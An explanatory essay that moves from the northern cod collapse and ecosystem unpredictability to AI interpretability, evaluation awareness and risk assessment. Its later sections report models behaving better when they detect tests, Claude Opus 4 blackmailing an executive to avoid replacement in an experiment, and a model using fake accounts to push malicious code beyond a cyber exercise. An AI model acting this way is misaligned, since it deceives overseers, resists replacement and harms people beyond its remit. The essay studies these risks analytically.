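Scientists estimated the stock from two main sources. Research ships trawled the area every year by a standard method, and commercial trawlers reported how much they caught for a given amount of fishing. The commercial catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but the research surveys always suggested a smaller stock than the commercial data did. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy of the government's science branch, describes how scientists usually chose a figure midway between the two estimates, although nobody could justify giving them equal weight.

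The catch rate rose partly because the trawlers got better at catching fish. If a fleet improves by 5% a year, after seven years it catches about 40% more per hour from the same number of fish. Cod also gather in dense groups, so a crew with electronic fish-finders can keep filling its nets while the stock shrinks. Inshore crews, who used traps and other fixed gear, had to wait for the cod to come to them. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, and they openly questioned the official account of the stock.

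In 1986 the research survey found far more cod than in the previous two years. Cod cannot multiply that fast, so at least one of the results had to be wrong. The scientists suspected the earlier, lower results because the water near the bottom had been unusually cold in 1984 and 1985, which might have kept cod out of the survey area. The surveys had also found fewer flatfish, even though few boats were catching them. So the scientists trusted the 1986 result and estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four or older.

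By early 1989 scientists had little doubt that the 1986 survey was the misleading one. They had cut their estimate of the 1986 stock to about 60% of the original figure. Boats had caught 251,000 tonnes that year, which was 17% of the stock as first estimated but about 28% of the stock as revised.

Under Canada's own rule, the catch for 1989 should have been 125,000 tonnes. The government set the quota at 235,000 to limit job losses. In 1990 an independent panel led by Leslie Harris urgently recommended less fishing, and the minister refused to cut that year's quota further because of the hardship it would cause. Emery gives these figures, in thousands of tonnes:

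| Year | Quota | Total catch | Inshore catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135 | 138 | 81 |
| 1982 | 230 | 230 | 113 |
| 1986 | 266 | 251 | 72 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 | 101 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 | 103 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 | 113 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 | 60 |

The 1987 overestimate was a scientific mistake, but scientists had corrected it by the time the government set the quota for 1989. The government still allowed almost twice the catch that its rule implied.

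On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the fishery for two years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (1992) estimated the weight of cod old enough to spawn at 50,000 to 110,000 tonnes, about a tenth of the long-term average. The closure lasted 32 years. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Economic Impacts of the Cod Moratorium* reports that the closure put about 30,000 people out of work, about 12% of the province's labour force, and that the province's population fell by a tenth over the next decade.

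### What destroyed the stock

Researchers still disagree about how much of the collapse was due to fishing. *Considerations on the Demise or Otherwise of Northern Cod* (Winters and Brattey, 1998) compares three explanations. Overfishing might have been reducing the stock since the mid-1980s without the surveys detecting it. Something else might have killed huge numbers of cod in the early 1990s. Or the cod might have moved inshore, where the research ships did not survey.

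Winters and Brattey reject the first explanation. Ransom Myers and Noel Cadigan had used a model to estimate that the stock fell by about 75% between 1985 and 1991. That would be right only if the research ships had become about three times as good at catching cod between 1987 and 1991 while using the same gear and methods. Catch rates in inshore traps also rose slightly from 1986 to 1991. But Winters and Brattey admit there was very little direct evidence of mass deaths either.

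Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, tested another explanation, that too few young cod had survived to replace the adults. They found no such shortage in six Canadian cod stocks, and their data would almost certainly have revealed an overall drop of 20%. The role of the commercial catch rates is also in dispute. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, re-estimated the stock from research surveys alone. He found that the catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but he did not find that a wrong assumption about how catch rates relate to stock size was an important cause of the collapse.

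There is good evidence that the environment contributed. Capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1990 and 1991. *Climate hiccups and fisheries management headaches*, an account by a researcher on a 2025 study of climate and fish in the region, reports that 1991 was the coldest year since proper monitoring began after the Second World War. Some other bottom-dwelling fish collapsed too, although no fleet was targeting them. Government scientists now estimate that the natural death rate among older cod, M, rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. The share of fish that survive a year of natural dangers is e^(−M), so survival fell from at least 67% to about 8%.

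Fishing had probably left far fewer cod by the time conditions turned bad. The uncertainty about the cause affected policy, because the government blamed mainly ecological factors and planned for a recovery in two years, but the stock kept falling until 1995 even with hardly any fishing.

### The fishery in 2026

Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, which it raised to 38,000 in 2025 and to 59,000 in June 2026. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95% interval from 423,000 to 696,000. It gives a 70% chance that the stock is in the "Healthy Zone", the best of three official categories.

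Part of that improvement comes from changing the categories. Until 2023, scientists based the danger line on the size of the stock in the 1980s, and they have since replaced it with a lower one. According to the assessment, the stock's status has tended to improve by more than the number of fish justifies. In interviews with Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website, Jake Rice, a former chief scientist at the department, defended the change, arguing that the ocean can no longer support as many cod as it once did. He may well be right, but the new line depends on a judgement about the ecosystem that nobody can check directly.

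The data also still conflict. Scientists tag cod and ask fishers to return the tags. Boats are catching more fish, but tag returns have not risen, and nobody knows why. The assessment team left out all tagging data since 2020, which made its estimates more stable.

Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, asked the government to hold the total catch from all sources at 42,867 tonnes, but expects it to rise by about 55%. In the official projection closest to that increase, the stock has a 44% chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5% chance of being in the worst category. But the margin for error is much larger than in the 1980s. Fishing killed about 4% of the older cod in 2025, so even if the stock were half its estimated size, boats would be taking a far smaller share than in 1986.

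### Why knowing the species is not enough

In 1990, biologists knew a lot about cod, including what cod eat, when they breed and how fast they grow. What happened to the stock also depended on capelin, seals, cold water and trawlers, and on how these affected one another.

Robert Paine showed how much such relations can matter. He removed the starfish *Pisaster ochraceus* from one stretch of rocky shore at Mukkaw Bay in Washington State and left a neighbouring stretch alone. *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* (Paine, 1966) reports that the stretch without starfish went from 15 species to eight, because the mussels the starfish had been eating spread over the rock and crowded out the other seven. Paine later called such a predator a keystone species, because its effect is out of proportion to its numbers.

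The result also depends on which species researchers count. USGS's *Revisiting Paine's 1966 sea star removal experiment* (2016) points out that mussel beds shelter more than 300 smaller species. Removing the starfish therefore reduced the number of species occupying the rock surface but increased the number in the whole community.

Even predator and prey can switch roles from one place to another. In the 1980s Amos Barkai and Christopher McQuaid studied two islands off South Africa, a few kilometres apart. At one, rock lobsters ate whelks and kept them scarce. The other had large numbers of whelks and no lobsters. When the researchers moved 1,000 lobsters there, the whelks swarmed over them and ate them, and within a week no live lobsters were left. Someone who had studied only the first island would have expected the lobsters to eat the whelks.

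Many ecologists once believed that communities with more species were more stable. May (1972), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, showed that this does not follow from complexity alone. He imagined S species near a balance, each of which would return to its usual numbers at a rate of 1 if the others did not affect it. Any species affects any other with probability C. The strength of each effect is random, as likely to help as to harm, with a typical size of σ. The community is stable if every small disturbance eventually dies away. For large S, that happens when

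σ√(SC) < 1.

In a community of S species where a fraction C of the possible interactions occur, about SC other species affect each one. These random effects partly cancel, so their combined size is about σ√(SC), where σ is the typical strength of a single effect. If the combined size exceeds 1, it overwhelms each species' tendency to recover, and some small disturbances grow. With σ = 0.2 and C = 0.1, the limit is 250 species. A community of 200 has a combined size of 0.89 and is stable, while one of 300 has a combined size of 1.10 and is unstable.

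Real communities are not random. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2011) kept the strength of effects the same but arranged them in predator-prey pairs, in which one species gains and the other loses. This arrangement tends to correct disturbances because extra predators reduce their own food supply. With the same σ and C, the limit rises from 250 species to about 1,900. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) also includes the condition for a community in which the species in every pair either compete or help each other, which lowers the limit to about 93.

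So ecosystems with the same number of species, and equally many and equally strong links, can be stable or unstable depending on how the links are arranged. May's result shows that something about the structure of large ecosystems must keep them stable, not that they must collapse. A manager who does not know what that something is may damage it by accident. The condition also covers only small disturbances, so it does not apply to one as large as removing every starfish from a shore.

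### How managers act when they cannot predict

In the 1970s the ecologist C. S. Holling and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters proposed that managers treat their policies as experiments, an approach they called adaptive management. Managers write down rival explanations, choose policies that would have different results under each, and adjust those policies as results come in. For example, they might allow heavy fishing in one area and light fishing in a similar one.

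One of the best examples of a management experiment comes from north-western Australia, where valuable fish had declined and biologists could not tell whether trawlers were catching too many or destroying the sponges and corals they lived among. In the 1980s managers closed some zones to trawling and left another open. The valuable fish increased in the closed zones and declined in the open one, which supported the habitat explanation. Such experiments are rare. In 1997 Walters reviewed 25 attempts to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts, and found that only seven had led to large experiments, of which only two were well designed. Experiments take years, and someone has to accept lower catches to get the information. Canada now reassesses northern cod almost every year and adjusts the quota, which lets it correct errors but, unlike an experiment, does not test rival explanations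 against each other.

Safety margins are easier for managers to use, because they only have to allow a smaller catch than their best estimate supports. Assessing stocks and limiting catches has generally worked well. Ray Hilborn and colleagues found in 2020 that scientifically assessed stocks, which supply about half of the world's reported sea catch, were increasing on average. Canada also left a margin for northern cod by setting its target well below the level that would have given the largest catch, but the overestimate of the stock used up much of it. A margin has to be larger than the errors that occur, and managers learn how large those errors are mainly from their own past mistakes.

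Reserves, where nobody may fish, protect some fish even if every stock estimate is wrong. A 2009 review of 124 marine reserves by Sarah Lester and colleagues found that the weight of living things per unit area was on average more than five times as high with protection as without it. *The collapse of North Atlantic Cod* (2015) cites modelling by Quentin Grafton and colleagues in which a reserve covering 40% of the cod would have prevented the crash. That is plausible if fishing was the main cause. A reserve would have helped less against cold water or a shortage of capelin, and migrating cod would have spent part of the year outside it.

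Some ecologists look for early-warning signals that a system is close to a sudden change. In the catch model, a stock recovers more slowly from a disturbance as the catch nears the limit. With r = 0.3 and K = 1,000,000, a fleet that takes 27,000 tonnes a year leaves a stock of 900,000. After a small disturbance, the stock returns halfway to that level in about three years. If the fleet takes 74,250 tonnes, just under the limit, the stock settles at 550,000 and needs about 23 years. A stock that recovers this slowly fluctuates more widely, and its size is more strongly correlated from one year to the next. In principle, managers can detect both changes without knowing what is causing them.

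In one experiment, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory bass to a small lake in Michigan and saw warning signs more than a year before the food web had finished changing. But a 2023 study by Duncan O'Brien and colleagues found that the usual signals were unreliable in ordinary monitoring data from lakes. These signals also need long records and give no warning of a sudden shock. The Canadian survey series for northern cod began in 1978, so by 1988 it contained about ten data points, one of them badly misleading.

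In 2008, Daniel Doak and colleagues asked whether major surprises are inevitable in ecology. They used "surprise" to mean a large, unexpected change in a species' numbers caused by a process nobody had suspected. Most of the experienced field ecologists they surveyed had encountered at least one. Doak and colleagues concluded that better statistics would not remove this kind of uncertainty, and that managers should be cautious and ready to adapt. The survey is good evidence that surprises are common, but it does not show that nobody could have foreseen them. It also does not give their frequency in any particular fishery, which someone choosing a safety margin would want to know.

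### From ecosystems to AI

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay by Peter S. Park, uses the unpredictability of ecosystems to argue that studying the inside of an advanced AI system will do little to make it safe. The argument depends on computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can find out a system's future state faster than by letting it run through every step. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott have since made a related argument based on complex systems.

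The catch model without any fishing is reducible. A formula gives the stock after any number of years,

B(t) = K/(1 + ((K − B₀)/B₀)e^(−rt)),

where B₀ is the stock at the start. If 100,000 tonnes of cod grow at r = 0.3 towards a ceiling of 1,000,000, one calculation gives about 978,000 tonnes after 20 years, and nobody has to work out the years in between. Park cites ecologists who think that real ecosystems often allow no such shortcut, because their parts interact in too many ways and because species create new conditions for one another.

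Park argues that an advanced AI system acting in the world would probably be similar. The best way to predict its behaviour would then be to run it in exactly the environment where people will use it. Simplified models could still give reliable but limited predictions. An ecologist, for example, may be able to predict roughly which kinds of tree will make up a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap. Park therefore prefers simple precautions, such as limiting what an AI system can do, to plans that depend on reading its internal workings.

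Several readers replied that safety may need only limited predictions. One, Erik, pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. Similarly, researchers might discover that a system checks whether it is being tested, even if they can't predict its every action. He added that running a system is a poor test for deception, because a deceptive system might behave well until it had a real chance to do harm.

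Another reader, Beth, thought the argument proved too much, because people are at least as complicated as AI systems, yet we predict them quite well from their goals and habits. Park agreed, but said his point was that it is hard to find someone's goals by looking inside their brain. He noted that biologists worked out what drives animals to mate almost entirely from behaviour, and still know little about which genes are responsible. A third reader objected to sorting systems into reducible and irreducible at all, because predictability comes in degrees. Chemists can predict much more than ecologists, and nobody yet knows whether neural network researchers will be more like chemists or ecologists.

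Park's best answer is that an AI system's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its weights. Researchers might correctly identify a mechanism and still not know how it will respond to a situation they have never tried, much as Barkai and McQuaid's lobsters were predators at one island and prey at the other. This limits interpretability, but it limits testing just as much. If a system can be judged only in the exact environment where it will be used, laboratory tests are not enough either, and developers rarely know that environment in advance.

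The essay also does not establish that large neural networks are irreducible in the ways that matter. The Alignment Research Center found a shortcut for predicting how often its ten-weight network errs. It found none for the 432-weight network, but one may still exist. Similarly, scientists failed to predict the collapse of northern cod at least partly because of ordinary mistakes. Better use of the surveys they already had would have given a more accurate stock estimate.

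The comparison with ecosystems is weakest as a reason to use AI. People had lived from the fish of the north-west Atlantic for centuries before anyone could model them, so Canada had to decide how much to catch without a full explanation of the ecosystem. Developers can hold an AI system back, release it for one task at a time, or test copies of it in isolation, which fishery managers cannot do with an ocean. These choices are easiest before people come to depend on a system. By 1989 tens of thousands of jobs depended on the cod, which made it hard for the government to cut the quota.

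## Large language models: what is known of their workings and what testing can show

Developers can forecast a large language model's average error before they train it. After training, researchers can describe what many of its parts do and trace how it arrives at some simple answers. They still cannot reliably predict from this how the model will behave in a situation nobody has tried. They therefore also test it, but some models can now detect when someone is testing them.

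### Regularities in training

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure its error by the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power, C, in training:

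loss = a × C^(−0.05)

Here a is a constant. Using ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. This would lower a loss of 2.0 to 1.78, raising the probability that the model typically gives the correct token from about 14% to about 17%. Larger networks and more training text reduce the loss in similarly regular ways. Researchers call these relations scaling laws.

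Nobody knows what sets the exponent in a scaling law. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists several candidates, including patterns in the training text and the design of the network, but no theory reliably predicts the exponent for realistic models. Scaling laws also predict only a model's average loss, and two models with the same loss could differ in how well they multiply or in what they advise someone to do about a rash.

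Simon and colleagues expect such regularities to grow into a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used for decades before Newton explained them.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found another regularity in real networks: the sharpest curvature of the loss tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, and then stays close to it. Here η is a step size that the developers choose, and training changes the weights in small steps meant to reduce the loss. Suppose one weight is a distance x from its best value, and the extra loss is ½sx², where s measures how sharply the loss curves. Each step changes x to (1 − ηs)x. With η = 0.1 and s = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weight settles. With s = 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so the weight swings further and further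 away. The boundary is s = 2/η, which is 20 here. Theorists can explain fairly well why the curvature stays near this boundary, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

A theory of this kind could replace much of the trial and error in training. Simon and colleagues accept that it could not by itself explain what a model's internal activity means. For that, they look to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the mechanisms inside trained networks. They compare the two fields to physics and biology.

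Researchers report that separately trained networks often represent information in similar ways, especially as the networks improve. If whole mechanisms were similar too, researchers could apply what they learned from one model to others, much as doctors apply what they know about kidneys to a new patient. But how similar two networks appear depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

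### Features and circuits

At each stage of its calculation, a language model represents the text as lists of numbers, often thousands of numbers long. For several years most researchers believed that models fit more concepts into these lists than the lists have entries, an idea called superposition. A list of two numbers, for example, could hold three concepts if each had its own direction:

- cats: (1, 0)
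- music: (−0.5, 0.87)
- bridges: (−0.5, −0.87)

If the text is about music at strength 2, the list is (−1, 1.73). To find the concept, a researcher multiplies the list by each direction, entry by entry, adds up the results and replaces negative totals with zero. This correctly gives 0 for cats, 2 for music and 0 for bridges. If cats and music are both present at strength 1, the same method gives only 0.5 for each. The method therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.

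A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns such directions from examples. It takes one of the model's lists, h, and calculates a strength f for each of its possible features in much the same way. It then adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths, which gives a reconstructed list, ĥ. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this sum as small as possible:

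|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers or another AI model then read the passages in which a feature is strongest and name it.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes. But the list of features is far from complete. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

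The reconstructions also lose information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) uses scaling laws to estimate how much. When researchers replaced a model's internal lists of numbers at a single layer with an autoencoder's reconstructions, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

Circuit tracing tries to show how features lead to one another and finally to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, roughly as follows:

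1. They trained a substitute for part of the model, in which features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder do the work of the neurons.
2. They ran a prompt, recorded which features were active, and added a correction wherever the substitute differed from the original.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones. A feature with strength 2 and a connection of weight 0.3 contributes 0.6.
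4. They dropped the features that contributed little and grouped the others by meaning.
5. They altered features in the original model to check whether its answer changed as expected.

The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital city, and together these led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model was using the intermediate step. They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, consistent with the model having memorised that the two go together.

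The method can also reveal a procedure that the model's own explanation leaves out. To add 36 and 59, the model used one route to estimate the sum and another to work out that its last digit was 5. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations are partial. The corrections in the second step stand for calculations that the features miss, and the method does not explain what determines which earlier words the model uses.

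### Single neurons

A neuron in a language model calculates one number from the model's current list of numbers, multiplies its own fixed list by that number, and adds the result to the model's list. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because most neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they studied, even by their most generous measure.

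Several studies in 2026 reached a much more hopeful conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's activity as compactly as sparse autoencoders do, and they traced circuits through the neurons directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

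Cammarata thinks that most neurons that respond to a strange mixture of things began by responding to one of them, and that the other responses developed from it. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the combination was arbitrary.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Bible. In both cases it adds the name "John", because the answers are John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases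 they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

Cammarata's 90% figure comes from preliminary checks, and he acknowledges that it depends on how strong a response has to be to count and on what counts as one job. It is also only roughly comparable with the 1.7% figure, because both the models and the methods have changed.

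The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons more directly. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model, and another model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This test was somewhat easy because the comparison passages were random, and most random passages have nothing to do with a given neuron's subject, such as Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers switched neurons off and substituted activity simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

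Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the model's specialised parts raised the loss by 2.9%. By Kaplan's curve, training the model with roughly 56% of the computing power would raise the loss by the same amount (1.029^(−20) ≈ 0.56).

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The neurons may be readable one at a time, but a complete explanation of a single token gets longer as models grow.

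### Studying models from the bottom up or the top down

In the same 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he expects powerful AI systems soon and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find most of a model's faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within 5 to 10 years.

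Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in AI Frontiers with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. Meteorologists do not track every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore want researchers to start with large patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and learn to measure and change them. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic has invested heavily in mechanistic interpretability and Hendrycks helped develop the alternative.

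Their main argument, like Lillicrap and Kording's, is about compression. If a paragraph could capture what terabytes of weights do, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation therefore has to leave things out, and it tends to omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The findings from 2026 support this argument as it applies to explanations of a whole model. Describing each of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token in 15 words would take about 4.3 million words. The worry about unusual cases also applies to the neuron studies. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and removing weak activity raises it by 2.9%, to 2.058. If the whole increase fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8 and the model would give the correct token about 330 times less probability, but the average loss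 would look almost the same.

But people rarely need an explanation of everything a model does. Tracing the Dallas circuit answers one question about one prompt, and someone who wants to know whether a model is relying on a particular fact can ignore most of its neurons. The comparison with weather also gives Hendrycks and Hiscott only limited support. Forecasters ignore single molecules, but they calculate how heat, pressure and moisture move the air, which is a mechanism at a larger scale. Hendrycks and Hiscott would also look inside the model, so they mainly disagree with Amodei about how large the units of study should be.

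They also list methods that disappointed researchers. In 2021, researchers found a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In a 2023 study of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, researchers took months to find the parts involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

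Some of these problems now look less serious. With Shone and Dunlap's method, researchers can interpret a neuron that responds to different things in different texts, provided the neuron adds the same thing each time. AI agents can also write and test descriptions of neurons without months of human work. But the dead salmon paper's warning about plausible explanations of untrained networks still applies, and the practical results are mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as DeepMind found with autoencoders.

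The same study has more encouraging results. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and then check that it can no longer answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped them see how. It also helped them find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. It is no longer fair to call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", as Hendrycks and Hiscott did.

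But Amodei's scan is still a long way off. Most of the neuron studies used open models, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

### Models that recognise tests

Researchers running a drug trial do not tell patients or doctors who is getting the drug, but the drug itself, lithium for example, acts the same way in the trial as in ordinary treatment. A language model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This is probably the difference between AI and medicines that most weakens the comparison.

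In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were from tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92 on the measure used for the pneumonia models, on which guessing scores 0.5. Models were better at spotting tests when the task involved acting as an agent, for example by using software tools.

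A model may behave differently when it concludes that it is being tested. In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic described an experiment in which models worked for an invented company and learned from its emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

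Those runs may have differed in other ways too, so the figures do not prove that the belief caused the difference. A later experiment tested the effect of such a belief more directly. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. When researchers suppressed internal activity that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

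A 2026 case shows how hard it can be to tell why models' behaviour has improved. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. For example, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Better training might have changed the models, or they might have detected that they were being tested.

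Running more tests of the same kind cannot settle this. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of real cases, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see harm in

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of their tests.

The 95% interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.16% with 10,000 tests, and from about 0.094% to 0.106% with a million. The extra tests narrow the interval around the wrong figure. A model that did harm in 0.1% of all cases and never recognised a test would produce the same results, so nobody could tell the two models apart by counting failures.

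Carmakers have exploited the same weakness. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Repeating the tests on the same equipment would have kept giving good results. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the higher emissions by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

For AI, the nearest equivalent of a road test is to monitor models in real use, or to build tests from records of real work so that models find them harder to recognise as tests. Both help, but testers cannot safely wait to see whether a model will do something catastrophic when it has a real opportunity. AISI also reported in December 2026 that newer models are harder to monitor. The experiment with Sonnet 4.5 suggests that interpretability could also help, by letting researchers suppress a model's suspicion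 that it is being tested. They would still have to show that they had suppressed all of it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies already have to judge the risk of their models under these conditions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether its models might cause catastrophic harm because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic has raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

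In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed passages or blocked publication, but did neither.

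The reviewers' reason is like calling a drug safe because the dose is too small to do much damage. That can justify the dose, but not a larger one. The reviewers' reason also depends on knowing what the models can do, which people learn mainly from tests. Another limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

METR had given a similar reason in 2025, when it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, but considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

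## How much understanding a given use requires

METR and Anthropic were trying to judge the risk of something very rare from a limited number of tests. Drug companies have the same problem with rare side effects. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a series of tests with no failures can show.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians set this equal to 5%:

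(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none of them suffers liver failure. The true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, so if 10 million people then use the drug, as many as 10,000 could suffer liver failure. A developer who runs 10,000 tests of a language model without seeing a dangerous answer can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 dangerous answers over a billion uses. These are upper limits, and the true numbers may be much lower or zero. If 500 patients went through the Utah acne pilot without a serious error, the error rate could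 still be as high as 0.6%.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 questions, each worded 100 ways, and the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the developer has only 100 independent trials. The limit is then 3%, a hundred times higher.

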